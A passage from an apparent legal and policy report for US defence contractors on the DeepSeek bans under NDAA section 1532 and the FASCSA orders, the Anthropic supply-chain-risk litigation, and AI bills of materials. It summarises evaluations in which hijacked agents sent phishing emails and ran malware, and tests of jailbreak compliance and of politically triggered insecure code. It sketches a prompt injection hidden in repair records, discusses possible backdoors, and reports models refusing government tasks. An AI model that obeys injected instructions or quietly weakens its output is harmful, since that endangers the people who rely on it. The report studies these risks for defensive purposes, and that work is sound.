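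The larger group, covered AI companies, consists of suppliers of AI models or applications that are on the Consolidated Screening List or the 1260H list, are domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or are subject to unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those countries. "Unmitigated" means that the company has not made arrangements, such as a separate American board, that satisfy the Department. Congress required the Secretary to consider issuing guidance to exclude AI from such a company if the Secretary determines that it poses a risk to national security. Contractors have to stop using that AI only if the Secretary issues the guidance.

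Section 1532 does not ban all AI from the four countries, though some law firms have described it that way. Alibaba is a covered AI company because it is based in China, but that does not make Qwen covered AI. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, written just before the president signed the act, reports that the section prohibits the Department and its contractors from using AI from those countries. Freshfields includes covered AI companies in its definition of "Covered AI", which has the same effect. The four-country description is also too narrow, because a company based anywhere can be a covered AI company if it is on the Consolidated Screening List.

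By December 2026, no publicly known guidance extended the ban to these companies. The Secretary had to consider the question by 17 January, but had no duty to issue guidance or to announce a decision not to. The Department may have given instructions internally, and individual contracts can contain their own restrictions. A contractor that wants to build on Qwen should therefore ask the contracting officer in writing whether any guidance applies. It should also have a plan for replacing the model, because the Secretary could still issue guidance during the contract.

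The Secretary can waive the bans case by case on four grounds:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities supporting national security
- fulfilling mission-critical functions

When granting a waiver, the Secretary must also take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the resulting risks. Allowing waivers for testing is useful because the Department could hardly study DeepSeek's models for weaknesses without running them. Congress did not define "mission-critical functions", which gives the Secretary a lot of discretion. But cost and convenience are not grounds for a waiver, so a contractor that prefers DeepSeek only because it is cheap has no obvious case for one.

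According to AGORA, section 6604 of the act prohibits the "DeepSeek application", or any successor application or service, on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors operate. This wording fits the chatbot better than a downloaded model, so section 6604 seems narrower than section 1532.

### How a FASCSA order works

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets the government exclude a supplier without a new law from Congress. The act grew out of a 2017 DHS directive against Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that investigates possible supply chain risks. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier or product to the council, according to Inside Government Contracts'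 *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The council then reviews public and non-public information.

If the council finds an unacceptable risk, it can recommend exclusion, which stops new purchases, or removal, which requires agencies to take out what they already have. It notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond. The recommendation goes to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt, change or reject it. The council's recommendations stay private, but the resulting orders do not. A supplier can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified of an order.

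The government had this power for years before issuing its first order in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded the Swiss data protection company Acronis from intelligence purchases.

An order applies to contractors through a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, or a newer version numbered 52.240-91. Contractors must check SAM.gov for new orders at least once every three months, unless the contracting officer advises otherwise, and must include the clause in all subcontracts, according to Mayer Brown (2026). If an order could affect its supply chain, a contractor must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it provided a prohibited product to the government or used one to perform the contract. The clause defines this as a search for information the contractor already has and does not require an audit. A contractor that finds a prohibited product must report it within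 three business days.

This is a fairly weak test for AI, because a contractor that never asked which base model its supplier used may find nothing in its files. It could satisfy the clause and still deliver a DeepSeek model, which would violate section 1532 whether or not the contractor knew. The records on developers and base models that contractors need to comply with section 1532 will therefore also make the FASCSA inquiry much more useful.

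What counts as "use" is also somewhat unclear. National Law Review noted after the Acronis order that contractors would have to guess until the council responsible for purchasing rules settled the question. Suppose the contractor's accountant asks a DeepSeek chatbot to draft an invoice for the maintenance contract. The invoice is the only chatbot output the Department receives, but the accountant arguably used the chatbot in performing the contract. Banning DeepSeek for all work on government contracts is easier than arguing over such cases.

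### The three orders against DeepSeek

US agencies began blocking DeepSeek long before the FASCSA orders. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Department's networks, started on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's defence ministry did the same in February 2025.

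Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the civilian order on 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. However, Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which follows the published order closely, gives the July date, as do several law firms and news outlets. The order took effect when he signed it, almost three months before most contractors could have read it. Contractors have three business days to report after they identify a product, which should protect those that acted promptly after publication.

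The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchases, including from online marketplaces and lists of approved products. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) points out that the order lists third-party products under removal but not under exclusion. The difference probably matters little in practice, since an agency would have to remove such a product as soon as it installed it. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek in their own business.

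DHS did not define "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The phrase clearly seems to cover a search tool that sends its questions to a DeepSeek model, and a model that another company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights. It might also cover ordinary software whose programmer asked DeepSeek for help with the code, or a model trained on text that DeepSeek generated. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, tells contractors to look for third-party products "created using DeepSeek", which, taken literally, would include all four.

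Agencies can ask for an exception, for example because removal would disrupt a mission-critical function. They must describe the product, justify the request and set out any other steps to reduce the risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). CISA decides whether to grant the exception. Requests are due within 60 days of the order, but Bot Mutiny notes that DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. If counted from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. DHS will review the order within a year and annually after that.

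MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the civilian order does not apply to purchases by the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. The order also does not apply to civilian agencies' national security systems. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, whose full text is in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that all three orders require the exclusion and removal of products and services from DeepSeek and its affiliates, but define the covered products differently. The civilian order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. The other two orders give no reasons for the exclusion.

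Oddly, the widest restriction applies to civilian agencies, which generally have less to lose from sabotage than the armed forces. Section 1532 partly makes up for this by covering any use of DeepSeek in performing a defence contract, including as a coding tool. The Department's FASCSA order rests on a separate law, so a waiver of section 1532 would not automatically lift it, and a contractor needs written permission that covers both.

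### Whether the exclusion is justified

DHS issued its order partly because DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has wide powers to access companies' systems. It also noted that the company collects personal information when users open accounts, and that questions from US officials or their contractors could give Chinese intelligence useful material about people and programmes. DHS said the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

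Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's app and online service. But DeepSeek also publishes its weights, and a contractor that runs them on its own machines does not send its questions to China. The weights cannot contact a server unless the surrounding software allows it, and engineers can disconnect the machine from the internet. The flaws in the iPhone app do not affect such a system. CyberScoop also notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models, and that the order does not name other Chinese open-weight developers, such as Alibaba or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

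But running a model locally does not change what it has learned. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation in September 2025 that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its revision R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

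Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert them from their work. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

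The hijacking result matters most for the maintenance assistant. If the assistant can order parts, someone could hide an instruction in a repair record that makes it order the wrong ones, even if the system has no connection to China. However, the evaluation measured weak defences and political bias, and did not find a planted backdoor. The results also describe models from 2025, so they may not apply to newer DeepSeek releases.

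CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested in November 2025 whether political topics affected the code that R1 wrote. It used the published weights, without the filters on DeepSeek's own service. Researchers combined 50 programming tasks with many descriptions of the customer, some of them on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, and sent each model more than 30,000 prompts. R1 produced code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time with no such description, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

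CrowdStrike advertised an increase in insecure code of up to 50%, while the Tibet result is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the starting rate. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, even when its reasoning included a plan for the answer. CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from alarm about insecure code, but others can check its result because it is specific and anyone can download the same weights.

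The study is good evidence that a locally run model can behave worse in circumstances an ordinary test would miss, but much weaker evidence of sabotage. CrowdStrike itself suggested that the insecure code might be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Even without a political prompt, nearly one in five of R1's answers contained a severe vulnerability, which is reason enough to review its code before using it.

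The argument for exclusion is stronger when it relies on the fact that tests cannot rule out a backdoor, which the Chinese government could pressure a developer in China to plant. If an equally good model is available from a developer that an adversary cannot pressure in this way, the Department gives up little by choosing it. Exclusion therefore makes sense for a system that selects targets, and probably for one that decides which vehicles get repaired. The argument is less convincing for a researcher who runs DeepSeek on a disconnected computer to summarise public papers.

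This argument does not explain why the government singled out DeepSeek, because it applies equally to Qwen and Kimi, which contractors can apparently still use under section 1532 unless the Secretary issues guidance. A ban on named companies is easy to apply and understand, but a contractor could comply by switching to another Chinese model and remain almost as exposed to Chinese pressure. The Secretary could close this gap by issuing guidance on particular companies. The Department should also explain its decisions, since contractors cannot tell from its DeepSeek order whether similar models carry the same risk.

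### A base model trained on DeepSeek outputs

Suppose the maintenance assistant's open-weight model comes from an American company with no links to High Flyer, but the model's documentation shows that it was trained partly on answers generated by DeepSeek R1. This is realistic, because developers often train models on other models' answers.

Under section 1532 the base model is probably allowed. The American company developed it, and a model trained on some DeepSeek answers would not naturally be called DeepSeek's "successor". The company also used R1 before the contract began and for its own purposes, so nobody used R1 to perform the contract. The answer would change if the contractor's engineers had used R1 to write extra repair examples for fine-tuning, because they would have used covered AI in performing the contract, even if they deleted R1 before delivering the assistant.

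The Department's FASCSA order probably does not cover the model either, because Crowell & Moring found that the wording about products developed using DeepSeek is in the civilian order. The contractor should still check the definition on SAM.gov. If the contractor later offered the same assistant to the Coast Guard, part of DHS, the civilian order would normally apply. The base model was arguably "developed using DeepSeek implementations" because R1 generated part of the training data.

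The table compares this model with one that DeepSeek made itself.

| Rule | American model trained partly on DeepSeek outputs | Model made by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, outright ban | Probably allowed, unless the contractor itself used DeepSeek for the contract | Banned without a waiver |
| Section 1532, guidance on covered AI companies | Allowed, unless the developer is a covered AI company and guidance excludes its AI | Already banned outright |
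| Department of Defense FASCSA order | Probably allowed, subject to the definition on SAM.gov | Excluded and removed |
| Director of National Intelligence FASCSA order, for an intelligence customer | Probably allowed, subject to the definition on SAM.gov | Excluded and removed |
| DHS FASCSA order, for a civilian customer | Uncertain, because DHS has not defined the key phrase | Excluded and removed |
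| Section 889 | Does not apply to AI models | Does not apply to AI models |

The contractor should ask the American company which DeepSeek model it used, how much of the training data came from that model, and whether the company also started from DeepSeek's weights. If it did, the assistant would contain AI that DeepSeek developed, and the contractor should treat it as banned. If the company used only the outputs, the contractor should tell the contracting officer before delivery and get the Department's view in writing. For a civilian customer, reporting the model within three business days would be safer than relying on a narrow reading of the order.

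The model could be legal to use and still be unsafe, because training on another model's answers can pass on some of that model's behaviour, including writing insecure code. The contractor should therefore test the assistant for the weaknesses that CAISI and CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's own models.

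## When a domestic supplier is declared a supply chain risk

In March 2026 the Department of Defense declared Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from the Department's systems. The Department objected mainly to two limits that Anthropic set on military use of its models, rather than to foreign control. Contractors had to stop using Claude in defence work. In September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, and the court's reading of the law could apply to many other American suppliers.

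### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, began as a section of the 2011 defence authorization act. Congress worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Department's networks open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

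The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier directly. It is part of FASCSA, the 2018 act that is also the legal basis for the orders against DeepSeek.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
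| Effect on how it works | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the power covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Where a supplier sues | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

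Under either statute, the Secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

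In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's chatbot platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 then made "any lawful use" a required term in the Department's AI contracts.

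Relations got worse after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was a risk. But he did not identify anything the company had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

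On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Department's term. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

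### From the announcement to the removal order

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude even in its civilian business. The government later conceded that no statute authorised so broad a ban.

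Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September, and to write the restriction into all current and future contracts.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in federal court in California and in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in the California case on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States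 Department of War*. Contractors therefore still faced the FASCSA ban, even though Judge Lin had blocked the designation under the other statute.

### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that section 3252 targets covert acts by an adversary, not contract terms a supplier states openly. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on terms.

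The government's technical case had also weakened by then. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and that it cannot see the Department's prompts. To change Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

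Lin also found that the Department had broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any.

The judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair process. She drew part of her evidence from Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She set the designation aside but left the Department free to choose another AI supplier.

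### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based much of the decision on the word "manipulate" in the FASCSA definition. They read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Both readings are quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

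On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and the refusal denies the user a function. Katsas therefore called manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the words "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 suggest a hostile motive that FASCSA does not require.

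The wording of FASCSA gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" and put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts. People can also extract data for many reasons.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "or otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the acts listed before it, such as sabotage, and so covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation. Courts often read lists this way. For example, a swimming pool's ban on "glass bottles, knives or other objects" would not be read to include towels. Henderson also relied on the history of the act, which she read as a response to "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for using a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that Henderson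 thought Anthropic fit the definition.

Almost every AI developer would fit the majority's definition, because training a model means skilfully arranging how it behaves, and most commercial models refuse some requests. In National Law Review's examples from ordinary software, a company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its product, and one that sends updates could "manipulate" it.

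The requirement to consider less intrusive measures might still protect suppliers, but the majority did not apply it strictly. It accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of Claude's uses in each system. Anthropic argued that the designation branded it a security threat and harmed it more than ending its contracts would have. The judges were sceptical because the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. They also held that the government's need to act quickly justified letting Anthropic respond only after the designation.

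The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI for years while the Department kept expanding its business with the company. The Department acted only after Amodei refused the contract term, according to the opinion reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). This timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the exclusion, but it does not explain why Michael counted hostile press coverage as part of the risk. The courts' readings of two different statutes can be reconciled, but the courts reached opposite conclusions on retaliation from largely the same events.

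### Whether a supplier's limits are a security risk

The government's best argument is that whoever trains a model can make it fail when a user needs it. The developer's good intentions would not help a commander whose system refused an order in combat. The majority found that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Department considered authorised and necessary. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

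The court also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests malice or negligence.

Michael's most serious allegation is that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". He said the company's leaders told the Department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. That arrangement would be unworkable in combat. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

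Anthropic and Henderson argue that openly stated limits are not sabotage. A backdoor is dangerous because the victim does not know about it. The Department, however, had long known about both restrictions and could plan around them or buy a different model. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

The two restrictions were also terms in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. "Manipulate" describes a trained refusal much better than a contract term. The majority connected the two by reasoning that Anthropic might build its restrictions into the model. That is possible, but any developer with a usage policy might do the same.

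A model may refuse requests, which is a good reason to test it before relying on it. Openly stated limits are far easier to test for than a backdoor, because the tester knows what to ask. If the maintenance assistant refuses to explain how to repair a missile launcher because the question resembles a request for help with weapons, a few dozen test questions on launchers should reveal it. These tests are still needed when a supplier agrees to "all lawful uses", since a model can refuse requests that its developer never meant it to refuse.

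These arguments support the Department's right not to buy Claude more clearly than they support banning its contractors from using it. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that existing rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has barred. Her answer is incomplete, because those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products and the commercial version of Claude might qualify. The Department could also have written a narrower restriction into the contracts where a refusal would matter most.

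Michael repeated the government's case on CNBC on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms prevent customers from using Claude for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description goes well beyond the two restrictions in the court record and conflicts with RedState's account of what Anthropic allowed. Michael also said that the Department was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work. Freedom Bunker cites an earlier CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The removal order allowed a transition period, but the continued use makes it harder to believe that Claude was too dangerous to keep.

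### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

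In November, a think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief opposing a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the majority's definition covers common features of commercial software.

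Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition was publicly known at the time of writing. The exclusion remains in force unless the court or the Department changes it. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, it would probably set aside the FASCSA designation. Lin has already set aside the other designation.

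### What a contractor should do

Anthropic's victory in California does not release contractors from the FASCSA exclusion. National Law Review advises them to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. The same steps would apply if the Department excluded another AI supplier.

#### Read the scope of the order

A contractor should start with its own contract rather than Hegseth's announcement of 27 February. The restriction can come through the standard FASCSA clause, a contract modification, an agency directive or a request for certification. The FASCSA clause prohibits providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract", so a contractor can keep using Claude for commercial customers if that work is separate from the defence contract. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the whole federal government, but a contractor should check each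 civilian contract for restrictions.

#### Find direct and indirect use

The maintenance assistant runs on an open-weight model, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so the assistant's own model is not Claude. Claude could still be elsewhere in the project:

- as a model that engineers can select in their coding assistant
- inside the hosting subcontractor's monitoring or customer support software
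- in another company's document search or translation tool
- as the source of artificial repair records used for fine-tuning

The contractor should check software inventories, invoices, cloud accounts and network logs, and ask its suppliers which models their products use. Engineers may also have personal accounts that don't appear in purchasing records.

It is harder to say how the designation affects work Claude has already done. If an engineer used Claude in 2025 to write part of the assistant's code, the delivered code contains no Anthropic product, so removing Claude from the Department's systems would not naturally require rewriting it. The contractor should still describe the situation to the contracting officer and ask for a written answer.

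#### Separate defence work from other work

A contractor that keeps using Claude for other customers needs to be able to show that it keeps Claude out of its defence work. The simplest way to do this is to give defence staff separate computers and accounts on which Claude is blocked. A written policy alone would be weak evidence if the same engineers used one set of tools for every customer.

As with the DeepSeek orders, it is unclear whether running a shared business system on Claude, such as a human resources tool, counts as "use". Some contractors may therefore remove Anthropic's products entirely, which could be sensible for a small firm that works mostly for the Department. A large company with mainly commercial customers might save more by asking the contracting officer about the few doubtful systems.

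#### Plan a replacement

A contractor should plan ahead for the possibility that the government will exclude the developer of any important model. The Department allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which was barely enough for a full replacement. Courtney found that a security authorization alone can take that long, and the contractor also has to choose, adapt and test the new model.

A replacement model will not behave like the old one, even if it scores as well on general tests. Instructions that worked with one model may work poorly with another, and fine-tuned weights cannot be transferred to a different base model. If the government excluded the maintenance assistant's base model, the contractor would have to fine-tune another one on the 50,000 repair records and repeat the testing.

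The contractor can make switching models easier by keeping the training records, instructions and test questions in its own files, in formats that do not depend on one supplier. Engineers should connect the model to the rest of the system through a single component, so that they can change models without rewriting everything else. They should also test at least one alternative every few months on real maintenance questions, including some that a model might refuse.

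A replacement model needs the same origin checks as the original. Switching from Claude to a DeepSeek model would exchange one excluded supplier for another. The contractor should also compare the new supplier's usage policy with the Department's "any lawful use" term, because a conflict could cause the same dispute again.

If the order still permits use of the old model, the contractor should run both models on the same questions during the transition and compare their answers. Once the Department approves the replacement, the contractor should close the old accounts, cancel their access keys and check that no program still sends data to the former supplier. It should not run the excluded model after that, but it should keep the test results and the old configuration in case a court reverses the order.

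#### Certify only what was checked

Contractors across the defence industry have received requests to confirm that they do not use Anthropic's products, according to National Law Review. The forms vary and might cover one contract, every defence contract or the whole company. A contractor should not sign a statement that covers more of its business than it has checked.

Suppose the prime contractor for the maintenance assistant has searched its own systems but has not heard back from its host. It should not certify that its supply chain contains no Anthropic products. It could instead state that on a given date it searched the software, accounts and network logs used for this contract and found no Anthropic products, and that the host has not yet replied. If the customer insists on a broader statement, the contractor should finish the search before signing or ask the customer to accept the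 narrower wording.

The contractor should keep the search results and suppliers' answers with the certificate. If it later finds that an engineer has been using Claude for the contract, it should end that use, correct the certificate and report the product as the FASCSA clause requires.

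## Recording where models, data and parts come from

To tell whether a ban on DeepSeek or Claude affects its system, a contractor needs an inventory of the system's models, datasets, software and hardware. The inventory needs to record the provenance of each component, including who made it, what it was made from, and who has changed it since. These records also help trace which systems use a component later found to be harmful. In December 2023 researchers found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion samples, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list every image generator built from it.

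Much of an inventory consists of suppliers' claims. Hashes and signatures can show whether a file has changed and who signed it, but not whether a model behaves safely.

### What to list

The contractor should first record the base model's developer, exact version, download address and date, along with the hash of every file. The model's name is not enough to identify it, because developers release many versions and other people republish altered copies.

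Each round of fine-tuning needs its own entry, with the data, code and settings used and the hash of the result. Some fine-tuning produces a small add-on file, called an adapter, instead of a whole new model. An adapter may not work properly with any base model other than the one it was trained on, but Cesarano and Monperrus found that ordinary software tools do not track which base model an adapter belongs to. The inventory should therefore record this.

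The datasets include training and test examples and any documents the system searches while it runs. Those documents can change daily while the model stays the same, so the contractor should keep dated copies. For each dataset, the contractor should record who collected the data and how, who labelled them, and what was removed or corrected.

For code libraries, the source matters as much as the name. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a common tool for building models, used a genuine component with the same name from a different index. Smith and Ingram explain that the standard installer gave the public index priority, so it fetched the malicious copy, which stole usernames and files. An inventory that listed only the name "torchtriton" would not have revealed the substitution.

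The remaining entries are the format of each model file, the templates and filters around the model, the host and the chips. NCSC-NZ also recommends a registry of the model versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved. If production machines can load models only from that registry, the inventory is much more likely to match what is running.

### Software and AI bills of materials

The usual inventory for conventional software is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and the components inside those. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries, sets out the basic fields, such as each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash. Every new version of the software should have a new SBOM.

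These fields apply to AI software, but the agencies added none specifically for AI. CISA had said in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the AI-specific fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls it an "SBOM for AI" and published a minimum list of fields for it in May 2026. The group intends it to supplement the ordinary SBOM.

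| What a buyer needs to know | Ordinary SBOM | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the model | One producer per component | Several producers, including companies that did the pretraining or fine-tuning |
| What the model came from | Components it needs in order to run | Earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation |
| How the developer trained it | No field | Types of pretraining and later training |
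| Which data went into it | No field | Each dataset's origin, collection, labelling, sensitivity, licence and hash |
| Where users' data go | No field | Data flows, outside services, logging and use of the data to improve the model |
| Which hardware it runs on | Firmware at most | Link to a hardware bill of materials |
| Known weaknesses | No field, though buyers can match components to security advisories | Limitations, security measurements and a link to known vulnerabilities |

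An ordinary SBOM could be complete and still omit a banned base model. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. A fully fine-tuned model no longer needs the base model's file, because its own weights have replaced the old ones. Its SBOM therefore need not list the base model, even if DeepSeek made it. CISA also allows SBOMs to leave out files that are not code, which could exclude weights and datasets.

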